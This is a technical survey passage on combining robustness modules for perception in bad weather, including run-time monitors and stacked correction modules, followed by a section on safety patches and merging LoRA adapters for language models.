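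A weather label can be correct but too coarse for choosing the right module. "Rain" covers both drizzle and a cloudburst, and a module trained for one may not suit the other. *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications* (2025) calls for more detailed weather labels in datasets.

### Choosing a threshold by weather

The confidence thresholds that Taylor and colleagues set for each type of weather also depend on the router, because each one limits missed objects to 20% only in the weather it was set for. Keeping misses within that limit produces more false alarms.

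The condition that most needs its own threshold can also be hard to identify. On DAWN, that condition was fog. The threshold shared across conditions exceeded the limit in fog in 98% of 200 random divisions of the data, but estimators that used only the camera image could not isolate fog.

Choosing a threshold for each image didn't help either. Taylor and colleagues tried to predict the best one from the image's pixels, from the detector's confidence scores and from the detector's internal features, but every version failed tests whose criteria they had fixed in advance. One can always find a better threshold for a particular image in hindsight, but they attribute 87–91% of that advantage on BDD100K to chance.

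They now propose to decide box by box, without a weather label. The user sets λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If a box has a probability p of containing a real object, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. The system should therefore keep the box when

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the rule keeps every box whose probability is at least 9.1%. The rule for the fog module in the invented example has the same form, with λ = 30/15 = 2 and a cut-off of one third.

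A small model estimates p, the probability that a box is real, from the detector's outputs, such as the box's confidence, size and overlap with stronger boxes. The system therefore doesn't need a router, but weather still affects the estimates. In DAWN's foggy images, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off were real, so the model underestimated their chances and the rule would discard boxes worth keeping. Taylor and colleagues plan to test a separate correction for each condition, which would again require the system to know the weather. They have not yet added a limit on missed objects to the new rule.

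### When no module fits

All of these routers choose from a fixed list. If a truck raises a cloud of dust and the list contains only clear, rain, fog and snow, a classifier must pick one of those four. A router that weights each module independently may give them all low weights, but the system then falls back on the base model, which may not have been trained on dust either. The vehicle can still drive more cautiously if something detects the problem.

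Engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*. A monitor checks a complex system while it operates and intervenes when the system is about to break a safety requirement. *Responsible (use of) AI* gives the example of Auto-GCAS, an aircraft system that compares the predicted flight path with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Auto-GCAS can predict a crash from position, speed and a map of the ground, but no instrument directly measures whether a camera-based detector is missing pedestrians.

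MoDALAS, which Langford and colleagues first presented at a conference in 2021, uses a second neural network, called a *behaviour oracle*, for this purpose. It receives the same camera image as the detector and predicts how much the current conditions will reduce the detector's recall, the share of objects it finds. In the fuller version by Langford, Chan and colleagues (2023), the predicted drop in recall determines how the vehicle drives.

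| Predicted loss of recall | Status of the detector | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Little affected | Drive normally |
| 5–10% | Degraded | Slow down and keep farther from objects |
| Over 10% | Compromised | Stop |

*From Langford and colleagues.*

The engineers write the vehicle's requirements as a tree, with "navigate safely" at the top and measurable conditions at the bottom, such as a minimum distance from objects. While the vehicle runs, software fills in the current measurements, including the oracle's prediction, and checks whether the requirements hold. If one fails, the software looks up a suitable response and carries it out.

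The team built a prototype for a wheeled robot about a metre long and described how it would behave on a construction site. When a passing truck raises dust, the oracle predicts that the detector is degraded, and the robot slows down and gives people more room. When the dust settles, the robot returns to its normal settings. If sunlight reflected from a windscreen blinds the camera, the robot stops until the glare passes. These scenarios illustrate the design but don't measure how many accidents it would prevent or how often the robot would stop unnecessarily.

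Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describes how to train the oracle. Developers supply software that adds a condition to clear images, with adjustable settings such as the density of fog or the size and position of a raindrop on the lens. The method runs the detector on the altered images and records how much its recall falls. Langford chooses the settings with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies them and keeps those that differ most from the ones already found, with equal numbers for each level of harm. Random sampling finds too few failures to learn from, since most raindrops do little harm. In one example, it would have needed more than ten times as many settings to find a comparable number. The oracle trains on the images from the search and learns to estimate both the settings and the level of harm from an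 image alone.

An oracle could also serve as a router. With one for each module, the system could apply the module with the highest predicted recall and slow down if none is good enough. It would choose by expected accuracy, A(k, c) in the formula, without needing to identify the weather. Langford, Zilberman and Cheng have since described Anunnaki, a framework of loosely coupled services that monitor and manage learned components.

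### What a monitor can miss

The oracle can recognise harmful conditions for which no module exists, as long as its developers thought of them and could simulate them. It can also respond to severity, so light rain need not stop the vehicle. But it can't be relied on for a condition nobody anticipated. Langford acknowledges this limit for Enki, a related tool that generates test conditions in a similar way. Enki will not explore the effects of snow without software that simulates snow, though it can find unexpected combinations of the conditions it does simulate. An oracle trained on simulated dust may also misjudge real dust, just as haze removers trained on artificial fog failed on real haze.

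Even in familiar conditions, the oracle predicts only the detector's average performance, because its training labels come from recall over a whole set of images. A rating of "little affected" therefore doesn't mean that the detector has found the cyclist in the current frame. The rating is also relative to clear weather. In Langford's experiments, the detector found only 70% of pedestrians and cyclists in the unaltered KITTI images, and a condition that left this figure unchanged would count as harmless.

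False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. At 30 frames per second, a monitor that wrongly reports that the detector is compromised in one frame out of 1,000 would stop the vehicle about every 33 seconds. Requiring the warning to last for a full second would prevent most of these stops, but a car at 30 miles per hour travels 13 m in that second, half of its total stopping distance on a dry road.

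## What happens when rain and fog come together?

In a foggy downpour, a router can switch on the rain module and the fog module together. The third requirement for a robustness module is that it should still help when another module is also on. But each module learned its correction on images with only one condition, so both receive input unlike anything they were trained on.

Few real images are labelled with more than one condition. Each recording in ACDC, for example, has only one adverse condition. Most of the evidence therefore comes from images to which software has added several effects.

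### Counting the combinations

Each of n conditions can be present or absent, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 combinations with at least one condition. If the order in which the conditions affect the image also matters, the number of ordered combinations is the sum of n!/(n − k)! for k from 1 to n.

| Conditions | Combinations | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 6 | 63 | 1,956 |

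If each of six conditions could also be light, medium or heavy, there would be 4⁶ − 1 = 4,095 combinations before counting orders. No team can collect labelled images for all of them. The case for modules therefore depends heavily on stacking, because six modules that worked in any combination would need training data for only six conditions.

### Which effect to undo first

Suppose that rain falls close to the camera, in front of the fog, and adds a brightness r to some pixels. With the fog equation from the haze-removal example, the camera records

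observed = t × scene + (1 − t) × airlight + r

If the front end removes the fog first, it subtracts the airlight term and divides by t, which leaves scene + r/t. At t = 0.5, this doubles the brightness of the rain streaks. Removing the rain first avoids this, but dehazing still amplifies any rain that is left.

For the pedestrian 50 m away in dense fog, t is 0.368 and the coat has a brightness of 154 in the foggy image. A rain streak that adds 30 levels raises this to 184. Dehazing then gives (184 − 139) / 0.368 = 122, compared with 41 without the streak, so the dark coat looks brighter than the road behind it, whose true brightness is 100. If a rain remover runs first and removes nine-tenths of the streak, dehazing amplifies the remaining 3 levels to only 8.

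The better order changes if the rain is far away, behind the fog. Dehazing first then restores the streaks to their normal strength, which matches the training data of a rain remover trained in clear air. Real rain falls at every distance, so neither order is exactly right. Adding r is also a simplification. *All-in-One Video Restoration under Smoothly Evolving Unknown Weather Degradations* (2026) describes rain and snow as a semi-transparent layer that partly hides the scene, and notes that the mixture of weather changes gradually during a video.

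The same problem arises inside the network. In the batch normalisation example, a pedestrian's outline had a normalised response of 2 on a clear day. Fog reduced every raw response to 40% of its clear-day value, and a fog module corrected this by multiplying the normalised response by 2.5 and adding 3. Suppose that rain in front of the fog adds 2 to every raw response. Rain alone then raises the normalised response by 0.4, so the rain module learns to subtract 0.4.

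In rain and fog together, the outline's raw response is 0.4 × 20 + 2 = 10, which the network normalises to 0. There are three ways to apply the two modules:

- Rain module first, then fog module: 2.5 × (0 − 0.4) + 3 = 2, which is correct.
- Fog module first, then rain module: 2.5 × 0 + 3 − 0.4 = 2.6.
- Both corrections calculated from the same input and added up: 0 + 3 − 0.4 = 2.6.

Each module works perfectly in its own weather, but two of the three arrangements give the wrong answer. The third arrangement, which adds up the outputs of several adapters, is common in practice because it is simple and doesn't require choosing an order.

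### Effects that do not add up

Adding corrections would work if the effects of rain and fog on the image also added up. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Additive Composition* with four versions of the same street scene: clean, hazy, rainy, and both hazy and rainy. They added the change caused by haze alone to the change caused by rain alone, then compared the sum with the change in the combined image, both in the pixels and in the compressed representation that an image generator uses. In the compressed representation, the error was 35.7% of the true change for haze and rain, and 33.0% for haze and snow.

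Those two figures each describe a single example. A larger test combined darkness with snow in 200 scenes. The same increase in the snow's opacity changed the image more when the scene was darker, as one would expect of white flakes against a dark background, and the same amount of darkening changed it less when the snow was heavier. A snow module trained in daylight would therefore tend to undercorrect at night, even if it recognised the snow perfectly.

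### Six corruptions and 160 combinations

The most direct test of stacked modules uses image classifiers and artificially corrupted images. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) used six corruptions: changed contrast, blur, random specks of noise, inverted colours, a 90° rotation and a swirl. They trained the classifiers only on clean images and images with a single corruption, then tested them on 160 sequences of two to six corruptions.

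The 160 sequences include all 30 ordered pairs of corruptions and a sample of longer sequences, 40 with three corruptions and 30 each with four, five and six. Order matters for some corruptions. For instance, blurring a noisy image smears the specks of noise, but they stay sharp if the noise is added after the blur.

Mason and colleagues compared three systems on handwritten characters (47 classes), small photographs of objects (10 classes) and faces (388 people).

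*Ordinary training* fits one network to the clean images and all six individual corruptions. This corresponds to jointly training a weather model without any images that combine conditions, such as rain and fog.

*Contrastive training* uses the same images but adds a second error score, which is lower when the network computes similar features for every version of the same image. The idea is that features unaffected by each corruption alone might also be unaffected by several at once.

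The *modular system* starts with a network trained only on clean images and then frozen. For each corruption, the team trained one module, a few extra layers that turn the features of the corrupted image into those of its clean original. If z is the module's output and z′ the clean image's features, training reduces

−log( e^(cos(z, z′)/τ) / Σ e^(cos(z, z″)/τ) )

The sum runs over the features z″ of other images in the batch, and τ is a constant, here 0.15. The score is low when z points in the same direction as the features of its own original and away from those of other images. A second term rewards correct classification. To place a module, the team briefly trained a candidate at each position in the network and kept the one with the best accuracy on that single corruption.

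At test time, the system applies the module for each corruption in the image. Modules in earlier layers run first. If two modules share a position, they run in the order the software applied the corruptions.

All three systems were nearly as accurate as a clean-image classifier when only one corruption was present. On combinations, the modular system had the highest average accuracy across all three datasets in every group except pairs of corruptions on faces, where contrastive training was slightly better. Contrastive training otherwise improved only a little on ordinary training. Networks whose features changed least from one single corruption to another were generally no more accurate on combinations.

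So modules trained separately can work together on inputs that none of them has seen, but accuracy fell with every added corruption. Ordinary and contrastive training still did far better than chance on pairs and fairly well on three corruptions, but rarely beat chance on five or six. Some of this loss is unavoidable because blur and noise destroy information. But neither method matched clean-image accuracy on any pair, even when both corruptions, like inversion or rotation, destroyed no information and could be undone perfectly.

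The experimenters also gave the modular system information that a vehicle would lack: which corruptions were present and, where modules shared a position, the order of the corruptions. The other two systems had only the image, so this information may explain part of the modular system's lead. Training each module also required the same image with and without the corruption, which is possible when software adds the corruption but not in real weather.

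The results also varied with the random starting point. Mason and colleagues repeated each experiment with three starting points and chose one to present in the main comparison. With another, the modular system did better in some groups and much worse in others, particularly on faces. They attribute most of this variation to the choice of module positions. Two positions can work equally well for a single corruption but very differently for combinations, so a team that tests its modules one at a time could easily pick the position that handles combinations worse.

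Another system chained front ends, each trained to turn one kind of corrupted image back into a clean one. It did relatively poorly on images with two or three corruptions, largely because its results depended on the order of the steps. With more corruptions, it often beat all three of the other systems, so correcting features isn't always better than correcting the image.

### Searching for the order

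ROFER (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2023, *Robust Feature Rectification of Pretrained Vision Models for Object Recognition*) removes the need to supply the corruptions and their order by hand. It corrects the features of a frozen image classifier just after the first pooling step, which reduces them to a smaller grid. It can handle two types of blur, two types of noise, and low contrast.

ROFER works in a loop. An estimator predicts which kinds of damage are present and how severe each is. The system picks one kind and sets the estimated severity of the others to zero. A small network turns the remaining severity estimate into a set of filters, and those filters begin a short chain of layers that corrects the features for that damage only. The corrected features go back to the start, and the loop repeats until the estimator detects no more damage.

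The difficulty is choosing which kind of damage to correct first. If software blurs an image and then lowers its contrast, it makes sense to restore the contrast before removing the blur. ROFER has only trained on images with one kind of damage, so it hasn't learned how blur looks at low contrast and may start with the wrong step. It therefore uses *beam search*, which follows several promising sequences of corrections, or paths, instead of one. At each step, it corrects the features for two different kinds of damage and continues from both results. When every path has reached features that seem clean, it keeps the best. If it dropped no paths, three steps would produce eight candidates and five steps would produce 32.

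| Kinds of damage | CIFAR-10, classifier alone | CIFAR-10, with ROFER | Tiny-ImageNet, classifier alone | Tiny-ImageNet, with ROFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4 | 88.0 | 54.8 | 51.4 |
| 2 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 15.1 | 25.7 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 15.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

*Accuracy in per cent for the ResNet-18 classifier, from Zhou, Meng and colleagues. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet.*

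ROFER helps at every level of damage, but accuracy is still low. With two kinds of damage, it recovers about a fifth of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and less than a tenth on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes. It lowers accuracy on clean Tiny-ImageNet images by 3.4 points, because it still runs on them and sometimes corrects damage that isn't there.

Even with beam search, ROFER seldom finds the right order. On images with three kinds of damage, 12–25% of the selected features had gone through the correct sequence of steps, depending on the dataset and the classifier. Following only the most likely path reduced this to 9–18%. Beam search also improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with three kinds of damage, from 21.5% to 24.3% for one classifier and from 17.3% to 22.7% for another. Most of the images that ROFER classified correctly may have gone through an imperfect sequence, which suggests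 that a wrong order more often makes the correction less effective than useless.

A comparison with two methods that had trained on combinations is more encouraging. On CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and compression damage together, ROFER scored 37.2% with one classifier, and the other two methods scored 35.6% and 36.4%. With a second classifier, ROFER scored 30.7%, and the others scored 30.5% and 31.2%. Training on single conditions was thus about as good as training on combinations in this test, though all the scores are far below those on clean images.

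ROFER is only partly modular. It leaves the classifier frozen, but it uses a single module for all five kinds of damage and trains that module's parts on all five together. Adding a sixth kind would require retraining the module.

### Adapters that learn together

Researchers often test combinations of weather effects on CDD-11, a dataset of photographs to which software has added low light, haze, rain or snow. Its 11 conditions are the four single effects, five pairs and two triples. The pairs include haze with rain and haze with snow, but no image contains both rain and snow.

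CDD-11 applies the effects in a fixed order, so a good score on it doesn't show that a system can handle other orders. *CURE* (2026) uses the same order in its training images but also stores partly degraded versions. For a picture with haze and rain, it keeps one copy with only the same haze and another with only the same rain. Engineers could use such copies to train a rain module to remove the rain from a foggy picture and leave the fog for the next module. To train the rain module this way, they would need fog images or software that simulates fog.

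CFANet, from Xue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CFANet*, restores images with several adapters active at once. Its router gives rain, haze and snow independent sigmoid weights. Each block of the network contains four bottleneck adapters. One is shared and always on, while the other three are private to one type of weather. If u is the block's input, the adapters contribute

A_shared(u) + w_rain · A_rain(u) + w_haze · A_haze(u) + w_snow · A_snow(u)

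The shared adapter can learn corrections needed in all three types of weather, such as restoring contrast. Without it, each private adapter would have to learn these corrections separately, and the network would apply them twice when rain and haze occur together.

Training adds a penalty to keep the private adapters different from one another. All the parameters of each private adapter are treated as one long vector, and the penalty grows with the average absolute value of the cosine between pairs of these vectors. It is zero when every pair is at right angles.

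The penalty made the adapters' parameters less alike, but this is weak protection against interference. Two adapters can compute the same correction with their internal channels in a different order, so their parameter vectors may be almost at right angles. Two adapters with very different parameters can also together push the same feature too far in one direction. A penalty on what the adapters do to the features would address interference more directly.

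| System | Haze | Rain | Snow | Haze + rain | Haze + snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneRestore | 32.52 | 33.40 | 34.31 | 29.99 | 30.21 |
| UniRestore | 35.29 | 37.29 | 38.02 | 33.14 | 31.85 |
| WeatherRemover | 36.88 | 35.44 | 36.41 | 32.66 | 32.72 |
| CFANet | 37.12 | 36.97 | 38.34 | 33.52 | 33.24 |
| PROBE | 36.95 | 35.21 | 36.91 | 33.23 | 34.32 |

*PSNR in decibels on CDD-11, from Xue and colleagues, except for PROBE, which is from Tang and colleagues. The first three systems are earlier restoration networks.*

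CFANet beat the best earlier system in this table by 0.38 decibels on haze with rain and by 0.52 on haze with snow. PROBE, Tang and colleagues' restoration network, was slightly behind CFANet on haze with rain and 1.08 decibels ahead on haze with snow. The comparison is loose because CFANet also trained on three large collections of rainy, hazy and snowy images.

Every system still does worse on combined conditions than on single ones. CFANet's PSNR on haze with rain is about 3.5 decibels lower than on either alone, so its mean squared error is more than twice as large. On haze with snow, its PSNR is 5.1 decibels lower than on snow alone, which makes the error about three times as large.

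These results don't show that separately trained adapters can be stacked, because Xue and colleagues trained the router, the adapters and the rest of the network together. The training images included CDD-11's combinations, so the haze and rain adapters could adjust to each other in the same mixture used to test them. A fourth type of weather would need a new router output and a new adapter, which the existing adapters would not have been trained to work with. The team notes that CFANet's performance on unfamiliar weather and on more complicated mixtures is unknown.

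The team also did not measure what the adapters contribute in combined weather. It removed parts of CFANet only in tests on haze, rain and snow separately. Adding the router and adapters raised PSNR by 1.37 decibels in rain, 0.52 in haze and 0.43 in snow. Turning on the training terms meant to prevent conflicts between adapters added another 0.65, 0.21 and 0.20 respectively. These tests leave out the case where two adapters are active, which is when conflict between them should matter most.

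Running CFANet before a detector did improve detection in real haze. It raised the mAP50 of a ready-made YOLOv8n detector from 50.5 to 53.5 on RTTS, the photographs on which Kumar and Chadha's haze removers made detection worse. WeatherRemover, which does well on CDD-11, lowered the same detector's score to 49.1. Neither test covered rain and fog together.

### Measuring the interaction

PROBE offers better evidence about what a system needs to know in combined weather. It first estimates the severity of each effect in every small square of the image. It then nudges the features slightly in the direction of one effect, such as haze, and measures how much the estimates for the others change. For effects i and j, with a step of size α along the direction aᵢ, the response is

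Rᵢⱼ = (severityⱼ(features + α·aᵢ) − severityⱼ(features − α·aᵢ)) / 2α

The system compares these responses with the ones typical for images that have only one effect at the same severity. The difference indicates how strongly the effects are interacting, and the restoring network receives this difference along with the severities.

The plain restoring network averaged 28.98 decibels across the 11 conditions of CDD-11. Giving it the severity of each effect raised this to 30.17, and adding the measured responses raised it to 30.77. Separate estimates for rain, haze, snow and darkness provided about two-thirds of the improvement, and information about how they interact provided the rest. A router that rates each condition independently supplies only the separate estimates.

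Tang and colleagues also tested combinations that were not in PROBE's training data. They added four effects to street scenes from Cityscapes, in all 15 combinations and at three severities, and trained PROBE on the 11 combinations that CDD-11 contains. PROBE averaged 35.4 decibels on the four unfamiliar combinations. Its overall average of 37.3 implies about 38.0 on the 11 familiar ones. The gap of 2.6 decibels overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because the unfamiliar combinations were also harder: three of the four contain at least three effects. A jointly trained network can therefore also handle new combinations after training on some of the others, so modules are not the only way to avoid collecting training data for every combination.

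### Combining conditions during training

To make training images, a team can also stack separately trained parts before the system is deployed. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), calls such a part a *model of natural variation*, a function G(x, δ) that takes an image x and returns the same scene under a different condition. The setting δ controls the details, such as whether the scene has a dusting of snow or a blizzard.

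Each of these models learns from two sets of images, for example one with snow and one without. The images need no labels, and the two sets need not show the same scenes, so this method avoids the paired images that Mason and colleagues required. If G₁ changes the contrast and G₂ changes the brightness, chaining them gives a model that changes both:

G(x, δ) = G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ)

Engineers then train one classifier on the altered images and the originals. In the simplest version, they create several random variants of each image and minimise the classifier's total error on the variants and the original. In a stricter version, they train on the variants with the highest error.

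In the thesis, a house-number classifier trained this way improved by nearly 25% over ordinary training when the test images had both higher contrast and higher brightness. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), the paper behind that chapter, reports results for five pairs of conditions. For each pair, the two models of variation were trained separately, and the classifier was trained without real examples of the combination.

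| Images | Conditions in the test | Ordinary training | Chained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Higher brightness and higher contrast | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| ImageNet | Higher brightness and lower contrast | 13.6 | 49.9 |
| ImageNet | Higher brightness and snow | 53.3 | 58.3 |
| ImageNet | Higher brightness and fog | 50.3 | 58.8 |
| ImageNet | Lower contrast and fog | 8.4 | 23.2 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Model-Based Robust Deep Learning.*

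Chaining helped in all five cases, by 5 to 36 points. However, the baseline is weak because ordinary training included neither model's altered images. A fairer comparison would be a classifier trained on both kinds of altered images but never on the two effects together. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from chaining. All the ImageNet test conditions were also artificial.

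Errors can still build up along the chain, since the second model receives images that the first has altered. But they do less harm than in a chain of front ends, where the detector has only the restored image to work with, because a strange-looking training image is one among many. Order also matters less, because engineers can generate images in both orders and train on both. The finished classifier needs no router and no extra computation.

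The models of variation also have some of the advantages of software modules. A model that learned to change brightness on one collection of traffic signs could be used unchanged with another collection. It raised a daylight-trained classifier's accuracy on night images from 47.6% to 73.0%. A better fog model could replace an old one without affecting the snow model.

The classifier itself is not modular. It has to be retrained for each new condition, which risks the negative flips on clear days that modules are meant to avoid. A team could instead keep its detector frozen and use the chained models to train one extra module for rain and fog together. Covering every combination of three conditions this way would take seven modules instead of three, which is manageable. Six conditions would take 63, so the team would have to choose the combinations common or dangerous enough to justify a separate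 module.

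## Can language models be patched one risk at a time?

Software companies fix flaws between major releases by shipping small patches. A company that distributes a language model might want to fix toxic or biased output the same way, with one patch for each risk. Each module would then target a kind of bad output instead of a kind of weather, which makes combining modules more important. Rain and fog modules have to work together only when it is both rainy and foggy. But a harmless prompt can lead to toxic text, so a toxicity patch has to stay on for every input, along with every other patch the company has shipped.

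### A patch made of 50 vectors

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, call their method *safety policy patching*. The patch is a shallow learned prompt of 50 vectors, placed before the vectors that represent the input text. The base model stays frozen. In Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800 parameters, or 0.003% of the model's total of about 7 billion.

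Training requires a safer model to learn from. The company needs only that model's text, so the safer model can belong to a different family or run on someone else's servers. Training has two stages:

1. *Imitation.* The safer model completes each training prompt, and training adjusts the 50 vectors to make those completions more likely.
2. *Preference.* Each prompt now comes with a pair of completions, a safe one (y₊) from the safer model and a toxic one (y₋) from the unpatched model. Training reduces −log σ(β·r), where

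r = log(π′(y₊)/π(y₊)) − log(π′(y₋)/π(y₋))

Here π is the probability that the unpatched model gives a completion, π′ is the probability with the patch, σ is the sigmoid function, which some routers also use, and β is 0.1. If the patch changes nothing, r is 0 and the error is 0.69. If the patch makes the safe completion much more likely relative to the toxic one, so that r reaches 20, the error falls to 0.13. Researchers call this method direct preference optimisation.

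Both stages are necessary. Imitation alone left toxicity close to its original level, while preference training alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

| Module | Parameters | Reduction in toxicity | Extra inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.2 million | 69% | 2.5% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 69% | 22.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 73% | 24% |

*Results on Llama-2-7B, from Arif and colleagues.*

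The patch does nearly as well as a LoRA adapter with 200 times as many parameters. Its speed advantage is less certain, because the 24% presumably applies to an adapter that runs separately instead of one merged into the model's weights.

### Two patches on one model

Arif and colleagues then tried to fix two risks in Llama-2-7B, toxicity and gender bias. They used 120 prompts that tend to produce toxic text and 144 prompts about people at work, and generated 25 completions for each. They tried three ways of combining the fixes:

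- *Averaging* takes two separately trained patches and averages their vectors, position by position.
- *Stacking* freezes the toxicity patch, trains another 50 vectors against bias with that patch in place, and then uses all 100.
- *Sequential training* takes the toxicity patch and trains the same 50 vectors further against bias.

Some runs also used *replay*, which mixes examples of the old risk into the training for the new one.

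| Configuration | Toxic rate | Sentences with gendered words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 66% | 10.0 |
| Toxicity patch only | 43% | 70% | 8.1 |
| Bias patch only | 0% | 1% | 13.2 |
| Averaged | 100% | 60% | 14.3 |
| Stacked, with replay | 83% | 15% | 7.6 |
| Sequential, with replay | 58% | 3% | 7.5 |
| Sequential, without replay | 58% | 9% | 15.5 |

*From Arif and colleagues. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion among 25. Perplexity, measured here on the toxicity prompts, is lower when another language model finds the text more predictable, which usually means it is more fluent.*

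Averaging the patches' vectors removed all protection against toxicity. Training does not make vectors in the same position in different patches correspond to each other, so their average may not encode anything useful.

The stacking result is more informative because the toxicity patch was still present and unchanged. The patch probably had less effect because each token's attention weights sum to one, so any attention to the 50 new vectors leaves less for the old ones. Freezing a module's parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay as effective when another module is added.

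Sequential training gave the best compromise. Replay helped with bias and fluency but did not improve the toxic rate, which was 58% with or without it. The result is also no longer modular, because a single patch covers both risks and the company cannot withdraw the bias fix while keeping the toxicity fix.

The bias patch alone produced no toxic completions and almost no gendered words, but its text was highly repetitive. On the toxicity prompts, a measure of repeated three-word sequences rose from 0.044 without a patch to 0.575 with the bias patch. In an example from another model, Vicuna with a bias patch continued "My friend likes gray color, and" and "My friend likes collecting, and" with almost the same description of a sociable friend who enjoys travelling. Text like this avoids toxicity because it hardly responds to the prompt. Arif and colleagues warn against treating the bias patch's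 toxicity score as a real improvement.

Their results do not support their conclusion that simple concatenation, placing patches end to end, combines separate patches into one that covers several risks. The table has no row for two independently trained patches placed end to end. The closest test is stacking, which trains the new vectors with the old patch present. Even with that advantage, the toxic rate rose from 43% to 83%.

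The exact figures are uncertain. In other tests of a toxicity patch on Llama-2-7B, the paper lists toxic rates of 12.5% and 18.3%, far below the 43% in this test. The rate is also a strict measure. If every completion had the same chance of being toxic, a 2.2% chance would be enough to produce a toxic rate of 43%.

### Why added adapters interfere

LoRA adapters interfere in a way that is easier to see from the algebra. When two adapters are active, a layer with weights W computes

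output = Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

Suppose x is an input meant for the first adapter. During that adapter's training, the output was Wx + B₁A₁x, and the later layers worked well with it. The second adapter now adds B₂A₂x to that output. This term is zero if A₂x is zero, but the second adapter was trained only on inputs from its own task, so nothing in that training made A₂x zero for inputs from other tasks.

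For example, let x have two features with values 4 and 1. The first adapter adds half of the first feature to an output, which raises it by 2. The second adapter subtracts 1.5 times the second feature from the same output. This correction is right for the second adapter's own task, where the second feature is usually large, but here it removes 1.5 of the 2 points that the first adapter added. The later layers then receive features that neither adapter produced in training.

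Averaging the two updates halves the unwanted term, but it also halves the useful one. Averaging the matrices separately is worse, since

¼(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two products connect what one adapter reads to what the other writes, and no training has ever tested those connections.

### Merging four public adapters

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, measured the damage with adapters that people had published online. They took four LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine, and added them all to the model's weights. They compared this naive merge with four other methods:

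- *Task arithmetic* multiplies every adapter's change by the same factor, here 0.5.
- *TIES* discards the smallest changes in each adapter. Where the remaining changes to a weight have opposite signs, it keeps only those with the prevailing sign.
- *MagMax* keeps only the largest change to each weight.
- *DARE* deletes half of each adapter's changes at random and doubles the rest.

| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
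|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 0.707 | 0.628 | 0.154 |
| Naive merge | 0.603 | 0.445 | 0.142 |
| DARE | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.144 |
| MagMax | 0.685 | 0.524 | 0.168 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.170 |
| TIES | 0.712 | 0.543 | 0.172 |

*Share of problems solved, from Aharon and colleagues. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, HumanEval programming tasks, and MATH-500 harder mathematics.*

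Task arithmetic and TIES recovered essentially all of the loss on GSM8K and more than half of the loss on HumanEval. DARE barely helped, probably because deleting half the changes and doubling the rest leaves their sum the same on average.

Some of the loss, however, comes from the individual adapters rather than from interference between them. Aharon and colleagues tested adapters one at a time. On GSM8K, the mathematics adapter alone lowered the score by 4.7 points and the general language adapter alone by 5.3, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. They describe the code adapter as neutral. If these effects simply added up, they would explain about 8 of the 10 points lost in the naive merge. Even the code adapter, used alone, lowered the HumanEval score from 0.628 to 0.598.

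No adapter clearly helped with GSM8K, so a merge that recovers the original model's score has limited the damage but has not combined any skills. Task arithmetic may do this partly by weakening all the adapters. That cannot be the full explanation, since weakening them further, with a factor of 0.3, gave a lower GSM8K score of 0.675. In a separate search, the best setting for the mathematics adapter was −0.5, which subtracts half of it. On the full GSM8K test, this setting beat the naive merge but not task arithmetic or TIES.

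On another model, Mistral-7B, merging two adapters did less harm than their separate results suggested. The mathematics adapter alone raised the GSM8K score by 2.9 points and the general language adapter alone lowered it by 13.3, for a combined loss of about 10. The naive merge lowered the score by only 5.1, so adapters can offset each other's damage as well as add to it.

Aharon and colleagues warn mainly about faulty adapters. Before any merge, they recommend checking that the adapter was made for exactly this base model and that it changes the weights by more than a trivial amount. One adapter advertised for Llama-3.1 was actually made for Llama-3. In a controlled comparison, including it increased the naive merge's loss on GSM8K from 9.2 to 21.7 points. Only 7.5% of 80 randomly chosen public adapters passed both checks. Some of the severe interference in earlier studies may therefore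 come from faulty adapters.

### Training adapters for merging

Merging rules like TIES work on finished adapters. Another option is to train adapters so that they will combine better later.

Chen and Tan (2026), in *HiP-LoRA*, start from the *singular value decomposition* of the base model's weight matrix, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part maps one direction of the input, vᵢ, to one direction of the output, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. Chen and Tan argue that the strongest parts support the model's general abilities, and that ordinary LoRA adapters often disturb these parts. When several adapters do so, the damage accumulates.

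Their method, HiP-LoRA, splits the adapter into two parts. The first can only change the strengths of the 32 strongest directions, by amounts φᵢ, and training penalizes these changes in proportion to Σ wᵢφᵢ². The weight wᵢ can grow with the direction's original strength σᵢ, so that the strongest directions are protected most. The second part is an ordinary low-rank update, restricted to inputs and outputs at right angles to those 32 directions.

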